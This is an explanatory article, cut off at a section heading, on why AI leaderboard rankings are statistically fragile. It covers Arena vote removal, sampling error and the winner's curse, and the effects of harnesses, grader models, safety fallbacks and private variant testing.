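Huang and colleagues tested how many votes they would have to remove from Arena's data to change the leader. They used a public set of 57,477 human votes from when two versions of GPT-4 led the rankings. Checking every possible group of votes would have taken far too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated all the ratings exactly.

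Removing two votes, 0.003% of the total, changed which model ranked first. In those votes, the second-placed model, GPT-4-1106-preview, had lost to two much weaker models, Vicuna-13B (ranked 43rd) and StripedHyena-Nous-7B (ranked 45th). Without those losses, it moved ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five.

Upsets have this much influence because the fit gives more weight to less expected results. If a model is expected to win 95% of its battles against some opponent, one loss pulls its rating down 19 times as strongly as one win pushes it up.

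Confidence intervals didn't fully solve the problem. Huang and colleagues repeated the test with Arena's older ranks, which let several models share first place. They needed 29 votes, or 0.05%, to change which models were in that group.

| Data | Votes or games | Removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.016% |
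| Vision Arena (prompts with images) | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena (web pages) | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

MT-bench was the most robust of the AI datasets. Huang and colleagues suggest that its 80 carefully written questions and expert judges explain the difference. These may help, but MT-bench also compared only six models, which made it less likely to include two of nearly equal strength. The basketball result suggests that closeness in strength matters a lot. NBA games have clear winners and professional players, yet 17 games out of almost 110,000 decided which team had the highest rating.

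Huang and colleagues searched for the votes whose removal was most likely to change the leader. Removing a few votes at random usually left the leader in place. When they randomly removed 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575 votes, the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. When they removed 0.1%, it stayed first in 97% of trials. On the other datasets, removing 1% at random never changed the leader.

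Recent leads should also be harder to overturn than the one between the two GPT-4 models. By a rough calculation for August 2026 that ignores Arena's reweighting, removing one of Fable 5's wins against an equally strong model would have lowered its rating by about 0.02 points. Erasing its 4-point lead would have taken about 200 such removals, or just over 1% of its votes. The two GPT-4 models must have been almost exactly level, and when models are that close, the choice of leader is nearly arbitrary whichever votes the table includes.

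Deliberate manipulation is a different problem, although it works for the same reason. Min and colleagues, cited by Huang and colleagues, found that adding a few hundred fake votes to 1.7 million real ones could change the top ranks on Arena. A company can also influence its ranking by privately testing several versions before release.

### The case for votes

Despite these problems, votes provide evidence that a fixed test can't, because users keep writing new prompts and a developer can't prepare a model for the exact questions in advance. A fixed test becomes less useful once its questions or answers appear in training data. Some Arena prompts repeat, but the July 2025 filter limits how much they count.

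The prompts also come from people who want an answer, and they cover more than a team of test writers could easily plan. Arena sorts them into categories, including eight groups of occupations such as medicine, law and software. It has another table for expert-level prompts, which are 5.5% of the total. Arena says these prompts distinguish between models more sharply than ordinary prompts do. That would make sense, because two good models may answer a simple question equally well.

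A preference table also has no maximum score. When the best models answer nearly every question on a fixed test correctly, the test can no longer rank them. On Arena, a better model can still win more battles, as long as users can see the difference. Seeing the difference is becoming harder. A user who asks for a proof or a long program may not be able to check which answer is right.

Arena also publishes much of its method. According to its *FAQ*, it chose Bradley–Terry because the model has a long record with paired comparisons, is quick to calculate and is easy to extend. The code that calculates the ratings is available as *Arena Rank*, published under the company's earlier name, LMArena, with a licence that lets anyone use and change it. A user can download a public set of about 140,000 votes and produce a ranking with intervals in a few lines of code. Neuhof and Benjamini used that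 code and data to check the rank spreads. Huang and colleagues found the two decisive votes in an earlier public dataset, where they could also read the prompts and answers behind those votes.

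## Sampling error and the overstated winner

Scores on fixed tests also have sampling error, because a test contains only a few of the questions it could have included. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool, so the test score estimates the share of that pool the model would get right.

### The error in a single score

The standard error is the typical size of the difference between the estimate and the true value. For a test that marks each answer right or wrong, it is:

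SE = √(p(1 − p) / N)

Here p is the score as a fraction and N is the number of questions. SWE-bench Verified is a coding test with 500 tasks, and in each one a model must fix a real software problem. In February 2026 the top score on its public leaderboard was 79.2%, or 396 tasks. The standard error is √(0.792 × 0.208 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 75.6% to 82.8%.

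Smaller tests have larger errors. With one attempt at each of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a score of 50% would have a standard error of 6.2 points. Artificial Analysis makes three attempts at each task, which reduces the error from a model solving a task on one attempt and failing it on the next, but not the error from which tasks happen to be in the test. Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of answering correctly ranges evenly across the questions from 0% to 100%. Two attempts at each question remove a third of the variance (the square of the standard error), and unlimited attempts would remove only two-thirds. In such a case, three attempts would reduce the standard error from 6.2 points to 4.6.

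The formula also assumes that the questions are unrelated. The 2,500 questions in the mathematics test MGSM are 250 problems, each in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in German will probably fail it in French. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. The standard error tripled on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

Which questions happened to be selected for a benchmark doesn't matter to someone who cares only about those exact questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving test whose questions are public. But most people read a coding score as evidence of how well a model will handle other code. Wang therefore criticises the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench for calculating its error bars only from the variation between runs.

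### Comparing two models task by task

Suppose a second model solves 386 of the 500 tasks, or 77.2%, 2 points behind the first. If the two models had taken different tests, the standard error of the gap would be √(1.8² + 1.9²), or 2.6 points, and the 95% interval would be ±5.1 points.

But both models attempted the same tasks. A task that both solve or both fail is no evidence that either is better, so only the tasks that one solves and the other fails matter. If the first model alone solves b tasks and the second alone solves c, the gap is (b − c)/N and its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N. The table shows four ways the same two scores could arise.

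| Solved only by the first model | Solved only by the second | Gap with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 80 | 2.0 ± 5.1 points |
| 50 | 40 | 2.0 ± 3.7 points |
| 20 | 10 | 2.0 ± 2.1 points |
| 15 | 5 | 2.0 ± 1.7 points |

The first row is about what one would expect if the models' successes were unrelated. The first model is clearly ahead only in the last row.

Real pairs of models tend to resemble the second row. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs on many tests and found that the standard error of the gap is usually about the same as that of a single score. Near the top of SWE-bench Verified, a model therefore needs a lead of about 3.6 points to be clearly better.

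Making more attempts at each problem also reduces noise. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models scoring around 50% must be 11 points apart to be told apart reliably if their results are compared as if they came from different tests. Comparing the results problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and averaging many answers to each problem as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

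*TraceDance* (2026), which builds tests from records of real work by AI agents, reports a pass rate of 33.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 (interval 28.7% to 38.2%) and 29.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro (interval 24.8% to 34.0%). These intervals overlap a lot, but the interval for the gap between the two models runs from 1.7 to 6.6 points, so Opus 4.8 was clearly ahead. The next four models were too close to rank.

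A leaderboard with one error bar per model can't show the error in the gap between two models' scores, because that error depends on which two are compared. Readers can calculate it only if the leaderboard publishes each model's result on every task.

### Why the highest score is usually too high

Sampling error is about as likely to raise a model's score as to lower it, but the highest of several scores is more likely to have been raised. Economists call this the winner's curse, a term from auctions for oil leases, in which the company that most overestimated the oil tended to win.

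Suppose two models would each solve 80% of all possible tasks, and luck moves each score up or down by 2 points with equal probability. The scores are then 82 and 82, 82 and 78, 78 and 82, or 78 and 78. The higher score is 82 in three of the four cases, so it averages 81. Each model's score is right on average, but the higher score is on average 1 point too high. With five such models, the top score is 82 unless all five are unlucky, so it averages almost 81.9.

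Real errors are closer to a normal distribution, or bell curve. The top score among equally able models is then their true ability plus the largest error. For two models, the larger error equals the average of the two errors, which is zero on average, plus half the distance between them, which averages 1/√π, or about 0.56, standard errors. For more models, the expected maximum has to be calculated numerically. The table shows the expected maximum for a standard error of 1.8 points.

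| Equally able models | Expected largest error, in standard errors | Overstatement if errors are unrelated | Overstatement if their correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.0 points | 0.7 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.5 points | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.8 points | 2.0 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.4 points | 2.4 points |

The last column is more realistic. If a test happens to contain easy tasks, every score rises together, which doesn't help any one model win. Only the error that models don't share inflates the winner's score, so the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − correlation). Wang's rule of thumb for gaps is equivalent to a correlation of 0.5.

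A record can also rise without any progress. In the table, the expected top score increases by 0.9 points as the number of equally able models grows from 5 to 20.

The winner's score is overstated more when the models are close in ability. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, simulated two models with true scores of 50.0% and 50.5% on a 500-task test. The winner's measured score averaged 51.5%, but its true score averaged 50.3%, and the worse model won 43% of the time. When the true gap was 10 points, the expected overstatement was less than 0.01 points.

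### Correcting the top score

Nobody knows the true scores on a real leaderboard, so Xu and colleagues estimate the overstatement by resampling the tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, the method works like this:

1. Make a table of results with one row for each of the 500 tasks and one column for each model.
2. Draw 268 rows at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some tasks will appear more than once and others not at all.
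3. Rank the models by their scores on the drawn tasks.
4. Take the model in first place, and subtract its score on all 500 tasks from its score in the draw.
5. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
6. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because scores on 268 tasks vary more than scores on 500.

The same calculation gives a correction for second place, third place and so on. Drawing whole rows keeps all models' results on a task together, so the method accounts for the models' tendency to fail the same tasks.

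The number 268 is 500 to the power of 0.9, rounded down. Ordinary resampling would draw 500 rows. But if two models are equally able, one will still be slightly ahead on the original 500 tasks by chance, and resampling with draws that large would reproduce that lead as if it were real. Smaller draws are noisier, so a chance lead has less effect on the result, but draws that are too small also obscure real differences. In simulations based on SWE-bench Verified, the winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average. Ordinary resampling reduced this error to 0.46 points, and Xu and colleagues' method reduced it to 0.21.

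The leaderboard of 27 February 2026 had 173 entries. Each entry combined a model with a harness, the software and prompts used to run it, so one model could appear several times. The two entries tied for first at 79.2% both used Claude Opus 4.5. The method lowers their scores by 0.9 points, to 78.3%. The correction for first place is 1.12 points, but the tied entries each receive the average of the corrections for first and second place.

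The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of the rises were smaller than 0.9 points. The median rise was 0.8 points, or four tasks. Comparing these rises with Xu and colleagues' correction is rough, because they estimated it from the later and larger table. The comparison is also lenient, because by Wang's rule even a 2-point rise would not usually show that the new leader was better than the old one.

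The draws also show how uncertain the order is. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of them, and the third-place entry, which used ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-Code, came first in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues give each entry a range of ranks that covers the middle 80% of its results. They then go down the table, adding entries to a tier as long as all the ranges in it share at least one rank. The leading tier has 13 of the 173 entries, and all 13 ranges include sixth place. With 95% ranges, the tier grows to 24 entries.

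Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks from five families. These are SWE-bench, Tau2-Bench (customer service), AlpacaEval and WildBench (answers judged by another language model), and LiveBench (a mix of question types).

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Correction, points | Entries in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 0.9 | 13 |
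| SWE-bench Bash-only | 500 | 41 | 76.8% | 1.1 | 6 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 510 | 12 | 36.5% | 0.6 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 1.5 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 395 | 14 | 44.3% | 0.9 | 4 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 3.1 | 5 |
| Tau2 Retail | 114 | 7 | 84.2% | 2.2 | 5 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.2% | 0.2 | 1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.8% | 0.5 | 3 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 0.1 | 2 |
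| LiveBench, pooled | 318 | 81 | 77.6% | 0.1 | 1 |
| LiveBench Coding | 128 | 81 | 86.7% | 1.1 | 2 |
| LiveBench Language | 140 | 81 | 69.8% | 1.9 | 4 |
| LiveBench Instructions | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 3.9 | 19 |

The two tests with 50 tasks have the largest corrections. Only two of the 14 benchmarks have a single entry in the leading tier. Some of the data is old (the WildBench results date from August 2024), so the table is better evidence about tests of these sizes than about current models.

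### How well the correction works

To check the method on real results, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks into two random halves. They used one half to pick the winner and calculate the correction, and the other half to measure the winner again. Over 200 splits of each benchmark, the winner's score in the first half differed from its score in the second by 2.38 points on average. The correction reduced this difference to 0.73 points. For second to fifth place, it removed about half of the difference.

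The correction reduced the error in the winner's score from 1.96 points to 0.18 on SWE-bench Verified. On LiveBench's instruction-following tasks, the error fell from 7.83 points to 3.22, still a large overstatement. On Tau2 Telecom, where the leader was far ahead, the winner's score was only 0.22 points too high before the correction and 0.41 points too low after it. The method therefore works best when the leading entries are close, which is also when a correction matters most.

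The overstatement shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend at least (δ/ε)² tasks to keep the expected overstatement below ε points. The constant δ depends on the models and the kind of task, and is about 25.1 for SWE-bench Verified.

| Largest acceptable overstatement | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 158 |
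| 1 point | 631 |
| 0.5 points | 2,522 |
| 0.25 points | 10,086 |
| 0.1 points | 63,035 |

With the same constant, a test of 66 tasks would overstate the winner's score by about 3 points. When coding tasks take a model hours, a test with thousands of them may be too expensive, so running each task more times is often the more practical way to reduce the error.

The theory behind the method assumes a fixed set of models, but developers see the leaderboard before they decide what to submit next. The theory also assumes that models fall into tiers, with exactly equal ability inside a tier and a clear gap between tiers. Xu and colleagues call this an idealisation. When real gaps are about as large as the noise, the correction can be too small or too large.

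Another assumption is that the tasks are independent, but the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 software projects. When Xu and colleagues let all tasks from a project vary together, the first-place correction rose only from 1.12 to 1.16 points, but the leading tier shrank from 13 entries to 4. Twelve projects are too few for a reliable estimate, so the 0.9-point correction is better supported than the 13-entry tier.

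The size of the correction also depends on the exponent, which Xu and colleagues set at 0.9. With an exponent of 0.4, each draw would contain only 12 tasks and the first-place correction would be 1.91 points. In all 14 benchmarks, 0.9 gave the smallest correction of the six exponents they compared, so their published figures are conservative.

### Confidence intervals for ranks

The ranges that define the tiers summarise the draws and are not confidence intervals for the true ranks. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) construct such intervals from direct tests between pairs of models, as they did for Arena's votes, except that here both models have answered the same questions. If 2 of 15 models are significantly better than a given model and 9 are significantly worse, its confidence interval runs from third to sixth.

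Neuhof and Benjamini correct for the number of tests using Sture Holm's method. With 14 rivals, the strongest difference must pass a threshold 14 times stricter than the one for a single test, the next strongest must pass one 13 times stricter, and so on until a difference fails.

Neuhof and Benjamini tested the method on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, with 15 models, 100 questions per subject and 100 versions of the prompt. Each model gave 570,000 answers. When they counted every answer as a separate observation, each model had only one possible rank. When they averaged the answers within each subject and counted the 57 subjects as the observations, the intervals overlapped, and any of three models could have been fourth.

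The average scores are the same in both analyses, but the first analysis applies only to the questions in the test. The second estimates how the models would rank if the test covered other subjects, which is less certain because models are good at different things. The same uncertainty applies to the Intelligence Index, which includes thousands of questions but only nine benchmarks. Its leader might not lead an index of nine other benchmarks.

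A difference can also be statistically clear but too small to matter. When Neuhof and Benjamini ignored differences of less than 2 percentage points, the ranks overlapped even when they treated every answer as a separate observation.

Readers usually look at the top row of a leaderboard first, which calls for a stricter kind of interval. Ordinary 95% intervals can each miss the true rank up to 5% of the time, so in a table of 100 models several could be wrong, and the winner's could easily be one of them. Neuhof and Benjamini also calculate wider intervals that have a 95% chance of all being right at once, so they remain valid for a model picked because it came first.

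Ordinary resampling is a poor substitute for pairwise tests when models are equally able. In simulations for their earlier paper, Neuhof and Benjamini found that when some models were tied, intervals from resampling contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals from pairwise tests. Xu and colleagues draw smaller samples to try to reduce this problem.

### Errors that more tasks do not remove

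Like ordinary confidence intervals, these methods can't detect faulty marking. If 5% of a test's tasks reject valid solutions, about 5% of the tasks in every random draw will too. A larger test with the same share of faulty tasks would reduce sampling error but not the error from faulty marking.

Training on the test has a similar effect. If a model has memorised the solutions to 20 of 500 tasks that it would otherwise have failed, its score is 4 points too high. The correction for luck doesn't remove this advantage, because those 20 tasks appear in the draws at their usual rate. OpenAI gave both faulty marking and training on the test as reasons when it withdrew support for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026.

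Xu and colleagues also list selective reporting among the problems their method does not address. If a developer tests ten versions of a model and submits only the best, the other nine never appear in the table, so the method can't account for them. The method also leaves out the variation from running the models or the judges again, because it uses one fixed set of results.

Even a small choice in how testers present the questions can outweigh sampling error. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) could put any of the models they compared in first place by changing only the character that separates the examples in a prompt. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate by Solomon Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If that applied to SWE-bench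 Verified, the 1.8-point standard error would be between 3 and 4.5 points.

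## How test settings change a model's score

A benchmark fixes the tasks, but the people who run it still have to choose how a model will attempt them. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the choices behind version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index. Some of them are:

| Setting | Choice for the Intelligence Index |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Instructions only, with no worked examples |
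| Tools | A command line for Terminal-Bench 4.0, none for HLE-Diamond (1,000 hard academic questions) |
| Output length | Up to 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words) for models that don't reason first, the developer's maximum for those that do |
| Steps | At most 500 per task on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 1,000 on Terminal-Bench-Science |
| Attempts | One, three or five per task, depending on the benchmark |
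| Grader | Test programs, or a language model such as GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Failed requests | Up to 30 retries |

Testers can reasonably score repeated attempts in different ways and get different results for the same model. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each task and makes three independent attempts at each one. Its expected score is 50% if testers average all the attempts, 87.5% if they require only one success in three, and 12.5% if they require all three attempts to succeed.

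When a test has a time limit, a model's score depends partly on how fast the model and its host run. On FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, Artificial Analysis grades whatever the model has written when time runs out. A score can also depend on whether the model can read images. On HLE-Diamond, a model that can't read them gets only the text of the 272 image questions, but Artificial Analysis still grades it on all 1,000 questions.

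Two organisations can publish different scores for the same model on the same tasks. The GDP.pdf benchmark, for example, has 100 tasks based on long professional documents. Its developer, Surge AI, gives models the original PDF and grades their answers with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Artificial Analysis gives them extracted text, with page images where possible, and grades their answers with GPT-5.6 Luna. It warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

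### Prompts and answer formats

Su and colleagues tried 30 different characters as the separator between the worked examples in a prompt. On MMLU, the gap between the scores with the best and worst separators was 18 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 24 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29 for Gemma 2 9B. A larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), was just as sensitive to the choice of separator.

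OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 78.6% when "@" separated the worked examples in the prompt and 33.0% when "?" did. Its average across separators was 69.3%, so most separators gave results much closer to the best than to the worst. Naming the separator in the prompt helped, raising Qwen's score by 14 points. This problem doesn't affect the Intelligence Index because its prompts contain no worked examples.

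*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) varied more settings. Twelve open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, answered the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions in 26 configurations. Twenty-four configurations combined six orders of the answer options with four prompt formats, and a program read the answer from the model's text. In the other two, the program picked the option the model gave the highest probability. Testers commonly use both methods.

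The table shows the four models that came first in at least one configuration. The standard configuration labels the options with letters, keeps their original order and reads the answer from the text.

| Model | Standard rank | Standard score | Lowest score | Highest score | Configurations in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1 | 88.0% | 30.6% | 88.6% | 16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2 | 83.2% | 52.0% | 83.2% | 1 |
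| Qwen3 14B | 6 | 79.9% | 55.9% | 80.4% | 8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 11 | 62.9% | 47.6% | 66.1% | 1 |

Changing the labels from letters to digits was enough to replace Gemma with Qwen in first place, whatever the order of the options. Gemma's median lead was about 180 questions and Qwen's about 100, while Llama and Mixtral each won once, by one and three questions. Which of those two came first was close to chance, but both wins came in the probability-based configurations, where Gemma fell to ninth and tenth. Gemma's lowest score probably comes from one of these.

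On average, 85% of the answers marked correct for a model in the standard configuration were marked wrong in at least one other. An answer counts towards this figure even if it was right in 24 of the other 25 configurations, so the figure doesn't mean that 85% of the correct answers were lucky guesses. If each of the 25 had an independent 7% chance of making a right answer wrong, 84% of answers would fail at least once. Real failures are not independent, but adding configurations can only raise the figure. Parupudi also doesn't separate wrong answers from answers the program couldn't read, so some failures may be due to format rather than lack of knowledge.

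On average, the models answered 75% of the questions correctly in the standard configuration. They got 60% right in all six option orders, 40% in all four prompt formats, and 31% with all three scoring methods (reading the text and two versions of the probability method). They got only 11% right in all 26 configurations.

Parupudi tested no leading proprietary models and does not claim that effects of this size carry over to them. Such effects probably don't carry over to the Intelligence Index, because none of its nine benchmarks is multiple choice. However, better models were not necessarily more stable, since Gemma 4 31B had both the highest standard score and the widest range.

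### Harnesses

When a model works as an agent, the harness determines which tools it has, how much of its earlier work it can see and when it must stop. For Terminal-Bench, Artificial Analysis runs every model in a simple harness called mini-swe-agent, which always shows the model its full history. Developers' own coding tools can work quite differently.

The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compared two harnesses on a set of software problems. OpenAI's models consistently did better in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own tool, than in Terminus-2, which gives a model only a command line. The gap was 25% for GPT-5 but 4% for the newer GPT-5.4. Newer models may depend less on the harness, although two models are weak evidence for a trend.

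The harness can also change how much a newer model appears to improve on an older one. In Terminus-2, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7 and Opus 4.5 scored 51.4, a gain of 5.3 points. Anthropic itself reported a lower score for Opus 4.6, 53.4, and 51.6 for Opus 4.5, a gain of only 1.8 points. Other settings may have differed too.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compared several harnesses, including Goose, OpenHands-SDK and OpenCode, and found that only the largest gap in results was clearly more than noise. However, the harnesses failed in different ways, and the pattern was the same with both models tested. For example, OpenCode tended to get stuck in idle loops until time ran out, while OpenHands-SDK often reached its limit on turns. Two harnesses with the same score can therefore require different amounts of money, time and supervision.

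### Language models as graders

A language model used as a grader can give different verdicts on the same answer. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured how much this affects rankings. Ten models each answered the prompts of three benchmarks once. Gemini 2.5 Pro and three Claude models then each graded the saved answers ten times, with the grader's version fixed and its randomness setting at zero.

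On Arena-Hard, which has 500 prompts, two runs of Gemini disagreed on 4.9% of verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about as inconsistent, at 5.2%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% of its verdicts.

Despite this, each grader put the same model first in all ten runs. With Gemini as the grader, the same models also made up the top three and the top five every time. The changes were lower in the ranking or between models with similar scores. On AlpacaEval 2, Gemini reversed the order of two Llama models in four of ten runs, where their average win rates against a fixed opponent were 39.6% and 39.3%. Rankings were less stable with Sonnet 4.5 as the grader, and its top three on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of the comparisons between runs.

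The top model stayed first because most of the noise averages out. If two runs disagree on 4.9% of verdicts, the grader adds a standard error of at most about 0.7 points to a win rate over 500 prompts. The choice of prompts adds about 2.2 points for a model that wins half its comparisons. Ayyagari also found that the prompts were a larger problem than grader inconsistency. With Gemini as the grader, six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models on Arena-Hard were too close to separate, and the number would have been the same with a perfectly consistent grader.

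This is good evidence that grader noise alone rarely displaces a clear leader. It is weaker evidence about a one-point lead on the Intelligence Index, because the ten models ranged from the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to Claude Opus 4.5. Saving the answers also removed the variation that comes from running the models again.

Replacing the grader changed the results more than re-running it did. Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 ordered 8 of the 45 pairs of models differently on Arena-Hard. On MT-Bench, Gemini gave an average score of 9.58 out of 10, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 7.64. Gemini was also the only grader to rank Gemini 2.5 Pro above Alibaba's Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard. It may favour its own answers, but Ayyagari notes that a length limit had cut off some answers, which graders may have treated differently.

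Artificial Analysis tries to limit such favouritism on its office tasks by using graders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It also assigns each pass-or-fail check to the same grader for every model, so a strict grader is equally strict with all of them.

### One model in several rows

More reasoning effort lets a model check its steps and try alternatives. It probably helps most on mathematics and programming, and least on factual questions whose answers the model either knows or doesn't. Higher effort also usually costs more.

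Leaderboards often list the same model more than once because its score depends on the test settings. Arena added Claude Opus 5 to its text table on 27 July 2026 in two rows, "high" and "max". Claude Opus 4.6 also had two rows, and in early August the version that reasoned before answering was 8 points and two places ahead of the other.

The effort level can also differ between tables. Arena tested Claude Opus 5.5 at "high" for text, "max" for web development and "medium" for search. Its ranks on the three tables therefore reflect the effort setting as well as the task.

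Testing a model in more than one harness can also add rows to a leaderboard. Arena added GPT-5.6 Sol to its coding table on 10 July in OpenAI's Codex harness, and again on 31 July without it. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* lists some agents in several variants because the model, settings and configuration can all change the result. An earlier version, *编程智能体基准测试*, compared Claude Opus 4.7 in the Claude Code, Cursor CLI and OpenCode harnesses.

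Arena also lists some models separately by host. In September 2025, it gave versions of the image model Seedream 4 that ran on the platform fal.ai different names from the version from the developer, ByteDance.

Extra rows make ranks harder to interpret, because a model in tenth place may have fewer than nine different models above it. A developer with several rows also has several chances to get a lucky score.

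### Changes behind an unchanged name

A score describes a model as its developer served it at the time of the test. Claude Fable 5 kept its name but changed considerably after its release on 9 June 2026. Anthropic screens requests to Fable 5 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous uses. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests. Testers who connected their own software to Fable 5 got a refusal instead, unless they switched on the same fallback.

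*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in deeplearning.ai's newsletter The Batch, describes how testers scored Fable 5 when classifiers flagged a question and Opus 4.8 answered it instead. Artificial Analysis included the answers from Opus 4.8, which made up about 8% of tasks on the Intelligence Index, and Fable 5 came first. The testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Fable 5 was second with 93.2% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5 scored 55.6% and was 94th. The first score partly measures Opus 4.8, and the second mostly shows how often the classifiers blocked science questions. Fable 5's overall score on the Vals Index barely changed, from 75.1% to 74.9%.

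Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June after the US government applied export controls to it. When the model returned on 1 July, it had a new cybersecurity classifier that flagged more harmless coding requests, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company Mercor tested both versions, with the results in Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*:

| Test | June | After 1 July |
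|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, connecting software systems | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| APEX-SWE, finding faults in running software | 69.7% | 50.3% |
| APEX-Agents, professional services | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Fable 5's overall APEX-SWE score fell by about 10 points. It still came first, 9.5 points ahead of Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 had been closer, the new classifier could have changed the leader without anyone releasing a better model.

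The re-release is probably also why Arena dropped the votes from before 1 July when it recalculated some of Fable 5's scores. Anthropic later replaced Opus 4.8 with Claude Opus 5 as the fallback, so a blended score from June doesn't apply to the current pair of models.

Testers can correct for a fallback only if they can detect it. Fable 5 launched with some safeguards that users couldn't see, covering requests about developing advanced language models. Anthropic apologised and told Fortune (2026) that it would make these safeguards visible. Until then, a tester could have mistaken the effect of a safeguard for a lack of ability.

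A change to the software around a model can have a similar effect. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in its coding tool, Claude Code, from high to medium, because long waits made the tool appear frozen. In its incident report, Anthropic named this as one of three changes behind users' complaints about worse answers and said it had resolved all three by 20 April. The model itself had not changed, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). The changes also did not affect the interface through which other software calls the model, so a leaderboard that used that interface would have been unaffected. A test of Claude Code with default settings, however, could have given a lower score.

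Hosting faults can be harder to notice. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. Anthropic found the first complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. A benchmark run during those weeks could have produced a low score without any error message. Retrying failed requests, as Artificial Analysis does, doesn't help when a request succeeds but returns a worse answer than usual.

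Developers also reuse names for new versions. In March 2026, Arena added a date to the name of an older version of xAI's image model grok-imagine-image and gave the undated name to the latest version. In October, it listed a new version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash under a dated name, separately from the version it added in September. Dated names keep the results of different versions apart, but they don't show whether the host, the safety filters or the fallback model has changed.

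## Private testing and tuning to the leaderboard

Developers also choose which version of a model to put on a leaderboard. Late in development, a company often has several candidate versions, or variants. On Arena, it can test them under anonymous labels before release, see the scores privately and release only the best one. This selective disclosure can raise the published score, either because the top-scoring variant was lucky with its votes or because voters really prefer it.

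### Luck and real preference

Suppose a company tests several equally good variants, and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, which is roughly the error after 1,200 votes. Because of the winner's curse, the highest of 10 ratings would be 15 points too high on average, and the highest of 27 would be 20 points too high.

Now suppose the variants also differ in quality, and their true ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points. Real differences and errors then contribute equally to the spread of measured ratings, so on average half of the winner's advantage is real. The table gives the expected gains in points over the average variant.

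| Variants tested | Luck, if all are equally good | Real gain, if they differ | Luck, if they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 15 | 11 | 11 |
| 27 | 20 | 14 | 14 |

Votes from new users remove the effect of luck on the score without removing any real gain. If the 1,200 private votes still count toward the score, another 1,200 votes after release would reduce a 20-point overstatement to 10 points, and 10,800 would reduce it to 2.

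The first few extra variants matter most. Going from one variant to 10 adds 15 points of luck, while going from 10 to 27 adds only about 5. Two companies that both test many variants therefore gain similar amounts, which mostly cancel out when their scores are compared, but a company that tests only one is at a disadvantage.

### Llama 4 Maverick

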